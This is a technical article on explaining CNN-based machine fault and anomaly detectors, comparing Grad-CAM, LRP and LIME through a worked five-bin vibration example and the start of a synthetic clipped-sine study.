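# Plausibility and faithfulness in explanations of CNN fault and anomaly detectors: Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME tested against labelled features

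## Fault detectors, heatmaps and the two questions asked of an explanation

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) are machine-learning models that detect local patterns in images, sound and other signals. Engineers train them to recognise damage in motors, gearboxes and bearings from vibration recordings, and to spot defects in manufactured parts from photographs. The networks can be very accurate, but they output only a label or a number, without reasons. Researchers have therefore borrowed explanation methods from image recognition, including Grad-CAM, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and LIME. All three produce heatmaps, which score each part of an input by how much it mattered to the model's output and usually show the scores as colours. Some authors call them saliency maps or attribution maps.

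Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm for imbalance in a large electric motor, meaning that the rotor's mass sits unevenly around its axis. The system displays the motor's vibration frequencies, with some of them in bright colours. An unbalanced rotor shakes the machine once per turn, so an engineer expects the bright colour at the rotation frequency. If it is there, the alarm looks credible. Mey and Neufeld (2022) propose monitoring of this kind in *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-Based Fault Detection*. They argue that a plant engineer can judge whether the network's diagnosis is plausible because many defects produce vibrations at known frequencies.

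In making that judgement, the engineer compares the heatmap with their knowledge of motors. They cannot tell by looking at the heatmap whether it correctly describes what the network did, which is a separate question.

### What the network does with a spectrum or an image

A Fourier transform converts the waveform from a vibration sensor into a spectrum, which lists how strongly the machine vibrates at each frequency. Mey and Neufeld's network takes such spectra as input. Its first layer slides a set of filters, each a short row of numbers, along the spectrum. At every position the network multiplies the filter's numbers by the spectrum values beneath them and adds up the products, so the sum is large wherever the spectrum resembles the filter. The review *Advancing machine fault diagnosis* (2025) explains that the resulting row of sums is a feature map, in which each point gives the strength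 of the filter's pattern at that place. For a photograph, the filter is a small square that slides in two directions. Training adjusts the filters' numbers until the network's outputs fit the training data, so nobody chooses the patterns by hand.

The network then usually sets negative sums to zero and applies max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each short stretch of the feature map. Max-pooling saves computation but loses some detail about position. Later layers repeat the process on the previous layer's feature maps.

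The bearing-fault network in *Rolling Element Bearing Fault Detection and Diagnosis with One-Dimensional Convolutional Neural Network* (2026) is a typical small example, though it takes the raw waveform as input rather than a spectrum. Its first layer has 64 filters, each 100 samples long, and its second has 32 filters of 50 samples. Pooling leaves 2,816 numbers, 88 for each of the 32 filters. A layer of 100 units combines these, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each type of fault. None of the intermediate numbers has a name such as "cracked outer ring", so an engineer cannot read the reasons for a diagnosis directly from them.

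### Fault classifiers and anomaly detectors

A fault classifier learns from labelled examples of healthy and faulty operation and assigns each new recording to one of the classes it was trained on. An anomaly detector usually learns from normal data alone and scores how unusual a new input is. *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2* (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026) sets out the procedure for a competition on machine sounds. The detector computes an anomaly score A(x) for a recording x, and the system declares the machine anomalous when A(x) exceeds a preset threshold. The baseline detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Trained only on normal sounds, it should rebuild normal sounds well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the score is the average squared difference between the input and its reconstruction.

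Examples of faults are scarce in industry, and *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) describes unsupervised anomaly detection as the predominant approach for this reason. Helicopter maintenance crews, for example, replace most parts long before they fail.

Labels help a great deal where they exist. In *Assessing the Viability of Unsupervised Learning with Autoencoders for Predictive Maintenance*, Sánchez, Reyes and colleagues (2026) tested supervised classifiers and an unsupervised autoencoder, none of them convolutional, on the same 742,625 snapshots of helicopter-engine data. The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.999 and the autoencoder 0.85. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, and its maximum is 1. About 18% of the autoencoder's alarms were false, and it missed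 about 11% of the anomalies. The comparison probably makes the classifier look better than it would in practice, because about 40% of the snapshots were anomalous, while faults often make up less than 5% of the data from working machines.

The heatmaps also explain different things: a classifier's explains why the model chose one class over another, such as imbalance over healthy running, while an anomaly detector's explains why the model scored the input as far from normal, without identifying a fault type. *Explainable AI guided unsupervised fault diagnostics for high-voltage circuit breakers* (2025) separates three tasks: detecting a departure from healthy data, telling fault types apart, and identifying the cause or the component. An anomaly score does only the first. This leaves the engineer with less to check the heatmap against, because an unspecified anomaly has no known place in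 the spectrum, as imbalance does. Mey and Neufeld tested only classifiers, and wrote in 2022 that the use of such explanation methods for anomaly detection remained open.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

Checking a heatmap against prior knowledge requires labelled features, which are parts of the input marked as relevant independently of the trained model. Experts can supply the labels. Decker, Lebacher and Tresp (2023), in *Does Your Model Think Like an Engineer?*, use the example of a crack in the outer ring of a bearing. Each ball strikes the crack as it rolls past, at a rate set by the rotation speed and the bearing's geometry. Engineers were looking for peaks at that frequency and its multiples long before anyone trained a network on the problem. Labels can also come from the way the data were made, since a researcher who adds a distortion to an artificial signal knows exactly where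 it is.

The terms for plausibility and faithfulness come from several fields and vary between authors. Much later work cites the definitions in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a position paper on language models by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a fault detector, a plausible heatmap agrees with what engineers expect or find convincing, and a faithful one accurately reflects what the network computed to reach its output.

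Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation loses information by simplifying the model, and a critic can always find some input on which it fails. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. They interpret a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others, which researchers can test, for instance by erasing the parts ranked highest. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not use human-provided labels, which matters for comparisons between heatmaps and labelled features.

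They call it dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Their example is a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because an obviously odd one would at least have put the judge on guard. The same holds for an engineer who must decide whether to stop a production line.

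Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the heatmaps that highlight content words, and their results would improve, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model made its decisions.

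### The four combinations

A heatmap can be plausible and faithful, one without the other, or neither.

Ideally, a heatmap is both plausible and faithful. Decker and colleagues show what such a heatmap would look like. Their CNN correctly identified a cracked outer ring, and its heatmap was brightest at the crack's impact frequency, where an expert would have looked. This makes the heatmap plausible. It was also faithful if the network depended on that peak, but the heatmap alone cannot show whether it did.

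A heatmap can be faithful and still look wrong. Suppose a technician recorded all the faulty bearings with the sensor cable next to a power supply, so that every faulty recording contains an electrical hum and no healthy one does. A network can separate the two classes perfectly by the hum alone. If it does, a faithful heatmap will be bright at the hum's frequency, where no bearing fault is expected, and the engineer may well conclude that the explanation method is broken. Vieira, Bauler and colleagues (2025) warn of this sort of interference in fault recordings in *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models*.

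Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, produced the effect deliberately with recordings of spoken digits. They added noise only to the zeros and trained a CNN on the recordings. The LRP heatmap for a spoken zero was concentrated below 50 Hz, in the noise rather than the voice. This looked like the wrong way to recognise a zero, but it matched the network's behaviour, since the network labelled 98% of noisy recordings "zero" whatever the speaker had said. They also found a case that nobody had planted, in which a CNN that classified heartbeats relied most on the signal's mean level, rather than the features cardiologists look at, in 44.3% of samples.

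The engineer with the humming cable might instead use an explanation method that highlights the tallest peaks in the spectrum. A cracked bearing produces a tall peak at the impact frequency, so the heatmap marks it and the engineer is satisfied. This heatmap is plausible but unfaithful, because the network still depends on the hum and will miss the next crack on a machine with better cabling. Methods that mostly reproduce their input are a practical concern. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) recounts a finding from image recognition that some heatmaps closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any information about the classifier.

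In the remaining combination, the explanation is neither plausible nor faithful. For example, a network might detect imbalance from the rotation frequency, as it should, while the explanation method highlights an empty band near the top of the spectrum, leading the engineer to distrust a detector that works.

A strange heatmap can therefore come from a problem in either the network or the explanation method, and Nauta and colleagues stress that visual inspection cannot show which. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a sensible-looking heatmap can come from a sound model and a sound method, or from a flawed model whose flaw a faulty method has hidden. Even so, visual inspection remains a common way to evaluate heatmaps. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at major computer-science conferences between 2014 and 2020, Nauta and colleagues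 found that about one in three offered only hand-picked examples as evidence.

### What engineers need from a heatmap

How much plausibility and faithfulness each matter depends on the job, and an engineer checking an alarm needs both. Tang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Rotating Machinery Fault Diagnosis*, write that maintenance engineers want to know which signs a model relied on and whether those signs fit the physics of the fault. Comparing the signs with the physics makes sense only if the heatmap correctly shows which signs the model used. Showing a heatmap also carries a risk, because people tend to trust a prediction more readily when it comes with an explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues note that people often do so without examining the explanation closely.

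To help find a badly trained model, an explanation must above all be faithful. Test scores often fail to expose such a model. Vieira and colleagues describe networks that learn to recognise individual bearings instead of signs of damage. These networks score very well as long as recordings of the same bearings appear in both the training and test data. In earlier studies that tested on unfamiliar bearings, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to roughly 40–60%. Vieira and colleagues also examined 18 papers from 2025. Of these, 17 split their data in ways that allow this overlap, and the other did not describe its split.

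Anomaly detectors can go wrong in a similar way. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used LRP to show that a simple detector of manufacturing defects relied partly on fine image detail unrelated to the defects. When they changed how the images were resized, the detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%. An implausible heatmap can help a developer find such problems, provided it is faithful. A team that chooses its explanation method by how plausible the heatmaps look may choose the one that best hides these problems.

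Developers can also use heatmaps to choose a model's inputs. Mey and Neufeld suggest leaving out frequencies that matter to none of the classes, though they say someone would still have to check whether accuracy holds up. This use depends on faithfulness much more than plausibility, because an unfaithful heatmap could lead the developer to delete frequencies the network depends on. Even a faithful heatmap describes one trained network, not the machine. When two frequencies carry the same sign of damage, a network may use one and ignore the other, and the ignored one could be more reliable on the next motor.

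## How Grad-CAM, LRP and LIME produce their heatmaps

Grad-CAM and LRP both work backwards from a network's output through its inner layers. LIME uses only the network's inputs and outputs, changing the input many times and recording how the output responds. Because the three methods compute different quantities, they can give different heatmaps for the same network and the same recording even when each is applied correctly. The following example shows how, using a spectrum small enough to work through by hand.

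### A five-bin spectrum and a small network

Suppose the spectrum of a motor with an unbalanced rotor has five frequency bins, with strengths (1, 4, 1, 2, 8). Bin 2 holds the rotation frequency. Bin 5 holds a resonance of the machine's frame, which is equally strong whether or not the rotor is balanced. The average healthy spectrum is (1, 1, 1, 2, 8), so only bin 2 distinguishes the unbalanced motor from a healthy one.

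An invented network applies two filters, each three numbers long, centred on bins 1, 3 and 5. It treats values beyond the ends of the spectrum as zero. The sum filter (0, 1, 1) adds the centre bin to its right-hand neighbour. The rise filter (−1, 1, 0) subtracts the left-hand neighbour from the centre bin, so its result is large where the spectrum climbs. The network then applies ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative results to zero. For this spectrum the sum map is (5, 3, 8) and the rise map is (1, 0, 6), where the 0 replaces 1 − 4 = −3.

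The output layer computes one score per class:

- Imbalance: 3 × the first value of the sum map, minus 8 × the middle value of the rise map, plus 2 × the last value of the rise map. That is 15 − 0 + 12 = 27.
- Healthy: 2 × the last value of the sum map, plus the last value of the rise map. That is 16 + 6 = 22.

A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. A lead of 5 points gives imbalance a probability of 0.993. The average healthy spectrum scores 18 for imbalance and 22 for healthy, so the network classifies both spectra correctly.

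### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, built their heatmaps from the feature maps of a single convolutional layer, usually the last. The method needs the gradient of the class score with respect to each value in those maps, meaning how much the score would change per unit if that value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over each map to get one weight per map:

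αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ ∂y/∂Aₖᵢ

Here y is the class score before softmax, Aₖᵢ is the value of feature map k at position i, and Z is the number of positions. The method then adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative results to zero:

heatmap = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

In the example, the gradients of the imbalance score are the output layer's weights, (3, 0, 0) for the sum map and (0, −8, 2) for the rise map. Their averages are 1 and −2. The weighted sum is therefore (5, 3, 8) − 2 × (1, 0, 6) = (3, 3, −4), and ReLU turns it into (3, 3, 0). These three values belong to bins 1, 3 and 5. Upsampling to the length of the input fills in bins 2 and 4, here with the midpoints of their neighbours, and the final heatmap is (3, 3, 3, 1.5, 0).

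The heatmap is bright at the rotation frequency and dark at the resonance, as an engineer would hope, but it cannot separate bin 2 from its neighbours. The resonance is dark partly by accident. The last value of the rise map, which comes from bins 4 and 5, contributed 12 of the 27 points. It disappeared because the −8 lowered the average for the whole map, even though the −8 belongs to a position where the rise map is zero.

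HiResCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM, multiplies each gradient by the value at its own position before adding up the maps, as Cai (2025) explains in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*. For this spectrum it gives (15, 0, 12), which adds up to the score of 27 and leaves the resonance bright. Cai's reason for averaging the gradients, as Grad-CAM does, is that individual gradients can be noisy or close to zero, while the feature maps reliably keep the layout of the input. The two methods give the same heatmap when the network averages each feature map just before the output layer, because all the gradients on a map are then equal. Mey and Neufeld's network passes every position separately to a dense layer, so averaging the gradients can change its heatmaps. In an extreme case, Taimeskhanov et al. (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, found CAM-based methods highlighting parts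 of an image that the network could not see.

The final ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. Selvaraju and colleagues tested its value by using the heatmaps to draw boxes around objects in photographs. Without the ReLU, the share of wrong boxes rose from 59.65% to 74.98%, because negative values often marked objects of other classes. They also note that Grad-CAM can replace the class score with any differentiable output, which in principle includes an anomaly score.

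### Coarse heatmaps and the choice of layer

Pooling and strided convolutions shrink the feature maps as they pass through a network. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional layer often has maps of only 14 × 14 or 7 × 7 (*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, 2026). Each value must then fill a square 16 or 32 pixels wide. Interpolation smooths the edges between the squares but cannot restore the lost detail.

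For a signal, Grad-CAM's heatmap is stretched along one axis. *Explainable AI for microseismic event detection* (2025) used linear interpolation to stretch it to the length of a seismic waveform, and describes the result as good enough to find the main wave packets. A narrow line in a spectrum is harder to locate. Selvaraju and colleagues found that their heatmaps missed very thin bicycles, and suspected that the 14 × 14 resolution was the cause.

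An earlier layer gives finer maps, for example 56 × 56, but these mostly record edges and textures and contain less information about the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that localisation became steadily worse at earlier layers. This need not hold for machine data. In *On the Soundness of XAI in Prognostics and Health Management (PHM)*, Solís-Martín, Galán-Páez and Borrego-Díaz (2023) tested five explanation methods on a CNN that uses 20 sensor series of 160 time steps each to predict how long an aircraft engine will last. Grad-CAM was the most robust of the five, but it worked best on a different layer from the one researchers usually choose for images. An engineer who receives a Grad-CAM heatmap therefore needs to know which layer it came from.

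### Very confident predictions

Selvaraju and colleagues take the gradient of the score before softmax. Some software takes the gradient of the probability instead, as Lerma and Lucas (2023) point out in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* With two classes, the chain rule gives

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × (∂y₁/∂x − ∂y₂/∂x)

where p is the probability of the first class, and y₁ and y₂ are the two scores. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5 and approaches zero as p approaches 1. For the five-bin spectrum it is 0.0066, so the gradients are about 150 times smaller than those of the score difference.

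Rounding can spoil a heatmap. Shrinking alone would not, because software usually rescales the values before displaying them. If imbalance led by 20 points instead of 5, p would differ from 1 by about two billionths. Standard 32-bit numbers cannot represent a difference from 1 that small, so the computer stores p as exactly 1 and calculates 1 − p as 0.

Mey and Neufeld could not extract a Grad-CAM map for what they call super-confident predictions. They addressed this with label smoothing, which trains the network towards probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95 instead of 0 and 1. At p = 0.95, the factor p(1 − p) in the gradient is 0.0475, which is large enough to leave a usable gradient. But label smoothing changes the network, so the heatmap explains a model trained to be less confident and cannot explain a detector already in service.

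Using the score before softmax avoids the problem without retraining. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat so that a network assigned a probability of more than 99.99% to "airliner". The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell to about 10⁻²⁰, yet the Grad-CAM heatmap for that class still marked the dog. They present this as robustness to tampering. It also means a clear heatmap for a class is no evidence that the network assigns that class a high probability.

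The score before softmax also has a drawback, because it leaves out the competing classes. In the example, each extra unit in bin 5 adds 2 points to the imbalance score but 3 points to the healthy score. A stronger resonance therefore makes the network less likely to diagnose imbalance, even though it raises the imbalance score. Lerma and Lucas show that adding the same quantity to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged but can completely change the gradients of the scores. Two networks that always give the same answers could therefore produce different heatmaps. Lerma and Lucas generally prefer gradients of the probability, but make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM.

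### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the output score and divide it among the inputs, one layer at a time. They call the quantity being divided relevance. Suppose unit j receives a contribution zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ from each unit i in the layer below, where xᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the connecting weight. The contributions add up to zⱼ. The basic rule, LRP-Z, gives each unit below a share of the relevance in proportion to its contribution:

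Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) Rⱼ

In the example, the imbalance score starts with 27 points of relevance. The first value of the sum map receives 15 and the last value of the rise map receives 12, because that is how much each contributed to the score.

The next step divides these amounts among the bins in proportion to their contributions. The sum map's first value was 5, with 1 from bin 1 and 4 from bin 2, so bin 1 receives 1/5 of the 15 points, or 3, and bin 2 receives 4/5, or 12. The rise map's last value was 6, with −2 from bin 4 and 8 from bin 5, so bin 4 receives −2/6 of the 12 points, or −4, and bin 5 receives 8/6, or 16. The heatmap is (3, 12, 0, −4, 16).

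The values again add up to 27. Bach and colleagues call this property conservation, meaning that the relevance in every layer adds up to the output. The negative value for bin 4 means it counted against imbalance, because a stronger bin 4 would make the rise towards bin 5 smaller. Conservation does not show that the relevance went to the right inputs. Bach and colleagues point out that many ways of dividing the score satisfy it, including some that make no sense.

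#### Why strong inputs light up

A much shorter calculation gives the same heatmap as LRP. The gradient of the imbalance score with respect to the five bins is (3, 3, 0, −2, 2), and multiplying each entry by the strength of its bin gives (3, 12, 0, −4, 16).

This holds for every ReLU network without biases, the constants that many networks add to each unit's sum. Consider an active unit j whose value aⱼ feeds the output through a weight vⱼ. Its relevance is aⱼvⱼ, and the share that goes to input i is

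(xᵢwᵢⱼ / aⱼ) × aⱼvⱼ = xᵢ × wᵢⱼvⱼ

The aⱼ cancels, leaving the input multiplied by the gradient along that path. Adding up the paths gives the input times the whole gradient. In deeper networks, the same cancellation happens at every layer. An inactive unit passes on neither relevance nor gradient, so both calculations give zero there. The two calculations also agree for max-pooling, since relevance and gradient both go only to the value that the pooling kept.

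Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved in *Not Just a Black Box* that, in a plain ReLU network, LRP's basic rule is equivalent to multiplying the gradient by the input. LRP is still more general than derivatives, as Bach and colleagues had claimed, because its rules also work for functions that have none. With other activation functions, the two methods give different results. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, found that with sigmoid and softplus, LRP concentrated its scores on a few features and gave no meaningful heatmap.

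Multiplying by the input tends to make strong inputs brighter in the heatmap. The imbalance score is more sensitive to bin 2 (gradient 3) than to bin 5 (gradient 2), but bin 5 gets the highest relevance because its vibration is twice as strong. The brightest colour therefore falls on a resonance that every healthy motor of this type also has. Mey and Neufeld observed that their LRP-Z heatmaps similarly highlighted strong vibrations, whether or not those vibrations distinguished the classes.

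The heatmap is not wrong, because gradient times input estimates how much the score would fall if the input dropped to zero. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) accordingly describes LRP-Z as having an implicit zero reference. The resonance raises the imbalance score compared with silence, but not compared with a healthy motor, which is the comparison an engineer usually has in mind.

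The estimate is also only linear. Setting bin 5 to zero would lower the score by 12 points, not the estimated 16, because bin 4's negative contribution would vanish too. Setting bin 2 to zero would lower it by 20 points, not 12, because the rise filter would respond to the new step up to bin 3 and subtract 8 points.

Shrikumar and colleagues suggest correcting for the competing classes by subtracting from each output weight its average over all classes. In the example, with the same network and spectrum, this changes the LRP heatmap to (1.5, 6, 0, −1, −4). Bin 2 is now the brightest, and bin 5 counts against imbalance, which matches its effect on the probability.

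#### Biases and the epsilon rule

Most real networks have biases, which can be included in the total zⱼ or left out. If the bias is included, the cancellation still works and LRP-Z still equals gradient times input, but some of the relevance goes to the bias. For example, if the sum filter had a bias of 1, its first value would be 6 and would contribute 18 points. Bins 1 and 2 would receive 3 and 12 as before, and the remaining 3 would go to the bias. Leaving the bias out of the total restores conservation, as *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes, but LRP-Z then no longer equals gradient times input.

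Division causes another difficulty. When large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is close to zero and the shares become enormous. Contributions of 8 and −7.9, for instance, give shares of 80 and −79. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε × sign(zⱼ)) × Rⱼ

Each unit now passes down only a fraction |zⱼ| / (|zⱼ| + ε) of its relevance, and ε absorbs the rest. With ε = 1 in the example's first layer, the heatmap becomes roughly (2.5, 10, 0, −3.4, 13.7), and 4.2 of the 27 points disappear. The change is small because both active units had large totals. A unit with a total of 0.1 would pass on only 9% of its relevance. Epsilon therefore reduces the relevance passed down by units whose inputs are weak or, as *Robust Explainability* (2021) puts it, contradictory.

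This can help in deep networks, where *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the basic rule as noisy. The geoscience study used a fairly large value, ε = 0.1, to get smoother results. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) calls the choice of ε somewhat arbitrary and points out that computing gradient times input directly needs no stabiliser, because it involves no division. Adding ε does not reduce the preference for strong inputs, since the input still multiplies every score. Mey and Neufeld compared both rules and chose LRP-Z because its heatmaps looked clearer.

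### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME to explain any classifier using only its inputs and outputs. LIME approximates the classifier near one input with a linear model simple enough for a person to read.

1. Divide the input into segments. For photographs these are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and for a spectrum they can be frequency bands.
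2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of segments replaced by something neutral, such as grey in a photograph. A list z′ of ones and zeros records which segments each copy z kept. The model then computes its output f(z) for every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original x, using π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). D is a measure of distance, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies become more different.
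4. Fit a linear model g that predicts the output from the list of kept segments, by minimising Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z′))². Its coefficients are the heatmap.

Ribeiro and colleagues keep the explanation short by first selecting a fixed number of segments with lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. The example has only five bins, so it needs no selection.

In this example, LIME treats each bin as a segment and replaces removed bins with zero. The five bins have only 32 possible combinations, so the fit can use all of them without random sampling. Each removed bin multiplies a copy's weight by one third, which is one setting of the exponential formula. LIME normally explains a probability, but here it explains the imbalance score so that its result can be compared with those of the other methods. The coefficients are (3, 18, −2, −3, 13).

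Bin 2 now comes first, ahead of bin 5. LIME removes bin 2, so its result reflects the extra 8 points that the network subtracts when the rotation peak is missing. LRP missed this effect because it followed the gradient at the original spectrum, where that part of the network was inactive. The coefficients also depend on σ. Equal weights for all copies would give (3, 16, −4, −2, 14), while a very small σ would give values close to (3, 20, 0, −4, 12).

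#### Segment size

Dividing the same spectrum into bin 1, bins 2–3 and bins 4–5 changes the coefficients to 3, 12 and 12, so the rotation frequency and the resonance tie. Removing bins 2 and 3 together leaves no step between them, so the 8-point penalty never appears. Bin 3 is also as bright as bin 2, only because they share a segment.

Real heatmaps show the same sensitivity. Ancona and colleagues used a simpler perturbation method, covering parts of a photograph with grey squares, and the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the squares were large. Mey and Neufeld found that LIME's results for vibration data depended heavily on the numbers of segments and features. They therefore averaged heatmaps over several settings, which gives a more stable result but combines heatmaps that measure slightly different things.

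For time series, Solís-Martín and colleagues tried two ways of dividing the signal into segments. One uses windows of equal length. The other places the cuts so that values within each segment are as close as possible to the segment's mean, which separates a peak from the quiet stretch beside it.

#### Replacement value

If we go back to single bins but replace removed values with those of the average healthy spectrum instead of zero, only bin 2 changes. It falls from 4 to 1, and the imbalance score falls from 27 to 18. The coefficients are (0, 9, 0, 0, 0), so the resonance no longer appears in the heatmap.

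LIME can produce different heatmaps for the same network, depending on the values it uses to replace parts of the input. With zeros, the heatmap shows what distinguishes the spectrum from one with no signal, while with values from a healthy motor it shows what distinguishes this motor from a healthy one. Zeros can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, since a running motor always produces some signal at its rotation frequency. Solís-Martín and colleagues list five replacements for sensor data: zeros, ones, the segment's own mean and two kinds of random noise. Global LIME, Mey and Neufeld's variant, uses data from the opposite class.

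Ribeiro and colleagues recommend reporting how well the linear model fits, because a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation even close to the input. This figure measures the fit only on the copies LIME made, so a good fit does not rule out a badly chosen replacement. With single bins and zeros, the linear model accounts for 97% of the weighted variation in the scores, yet it still gives the resonance 13 points. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that some behaviour cannot be explained with any choice of segments. For example, removing patches cannot explain a model that labels a photograph "retro" because the whole image is sepia.

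#### Random seed

With 30 segments there are over a billion combinations, so LIME has to draw a random sample. The sample depends on the random seed, the number used to start the random number generator.

Suppose LIME draws only six copies of the five-bin spectrum, just enough to determine five coefficients and a constant. If the copies are the intact spectrum and the five versions with one bin set to zero, the coefficients are (3, 20, 0, −4, 12). Another draw might contain the intact spectrum and versions without bin 1, bin 3, bin 4, bins 2 and 3, and bins 4 and 5. The coefficients are then (3, 12, 0, −4, 16), which happen to match LRP, and the brightest bin moves from the rotation frequency to the resonance.

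Larger samples make LIME's heatmaps vary less between runs. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in one test and describe the method as fairly robust to sampling noise. Fixing the seed makes a heatmap repeatable but hides how much it would vary with other seeds. Running LIME several times with different seeds is a simple way to check this variation, but it cannot detect a poor choice of segments or replacement, because every run shares that choice.

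### The heatmaps side by side

All the heatmaps below explain the same imbalance score of 27. The LIME columns use single bins and all 32 combinations.

| Bin | Strength | Grad-CAM | LRP-Z | LIME, zeros | LIME, healthy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 (rotation frequency) | 4 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | −4 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 (resonance) | 8 | 0 | 16 | 13 | 0 |

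The LRP-Z column and the last column are equally correct calculations from the same network, though an engineer would probably prefer the last, which marks only the rotation frequency. Disagreement between two heatmaps therefore does not show that either method has failed.

The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Grad-CAM and LRP need about as much as running the network forwards and backwards once, and Mey and Neufeld consider both fast enough to explain individual recordings in a monitoring system. LIME runs the network once for every altered copy. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one photograph with a large image network. A 2023 survey, *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, cites a comparison in which LRP took one to two seconds and LIME took 22. These times depend on the hardware and the network,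 but the number of runs is still the main reason LIME is slow.

| Method | What it needs from the model | Resolution | Cost per heatmap | Do repeated runs agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps of a convolutional layer, and gradients of the output with respect to them | One value per position in the chosen layer, stretched to the size of the input | One forward and a partial backward pass | Yes, for the same trained network and layer |
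| LRP | All weights and intermediate values, and a sharing rule for each type of layer | One value per input point | One forward and one backward pass | Yes, for the same trained network and rule |
| LIME | Only its outputs for altered inputs | One value per segment | One forward pass per altered copy, often thousands | Exactly only with the same random seed; approximately with many copies |

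## The vibration study that fixed the relevant features before training

The five-bin spectrum was easy to judge because only the rotation frequency differed between the unbalanced motor and the healthy one. The relevant features are rarely so clear in real recordings. Mey and Neufeld point out that an object's outline in a photograph shows where a heatmap should be bright, but a vibration spectrum has no comparable outline. They therefore generated two classes of artificial signals and defined the difference between them. They trained CNNs to tell the classes apart and compared the heatmaps from Grad-CAM, LRP-Z and their own variant of LIME with this known difference. They then applied the same three methods to recordings of a motor with weights attached to its shaft.

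Their stated aim was to evaluate the plausibility of the explanations. The artificial signals suit that aim because an exact rule, rather than an engineer's judgement, determines which features should matter.

### A sine wave with its peaks cut off

Each artificial signal is the sum of three sine waves. The main one is a chirp, whose frequency rises steadily, much as the frequency of a machine's vibration does as it speeds up. The other two have constant, higher frequencies, like resonances in a machine's frame.

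Mey and Neufeld leave the chirp intact in the *normal* class and clip it at ±0.7 in the *cut-off* class, so that it stays flat wherever it would otherwise pass those limits. The constant tones are not clipped and are identical in both classes. A heatmap that explains how the classes differ should therefore not highlight the tones.

In the waveform, clipping produces flat tops. The networks receive spectra, where the effect is less obvious. A clipped sine is still a repeating wave, and every repeating wave is a sum of sines at the fundamental frequency and its multiples, called harmonics. To find the strength of one harmonic, multiply the wave by a sine at that harmonic's frequency, average the product over one cycle and double the result. For a sine of height 1 clipped at c, this gives

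b₁ = (2/π) × (θ + c√(1 − c²))

b₃ = (4/(3π)) × c × (1 − c²)^(3/2)

for the fundamental and the third harmonic. Here θ = arcsin(c) is the angle, in radians, at which the wave reaches the limit. With c = 0.7, θ is 0.775 and √(1 − c²) is 0.714, so

b₁ = 0.637 × (0.775 + 0.500) = 0.81

b₃ = 0.424 × 0.7 × 0.364 = 0.11

An unclipped sine has a fundamental of 1 and no other harmonics. Clipping at 0.7 reduces the fundamental to about 0.81 and adds a third harmonic of about 0.11. The fifth harmonic is about 0.02, and the seventh is slightly weaker. The even harmonics stay at zero because clipping cuts the upper and lower halves of the wave equally.

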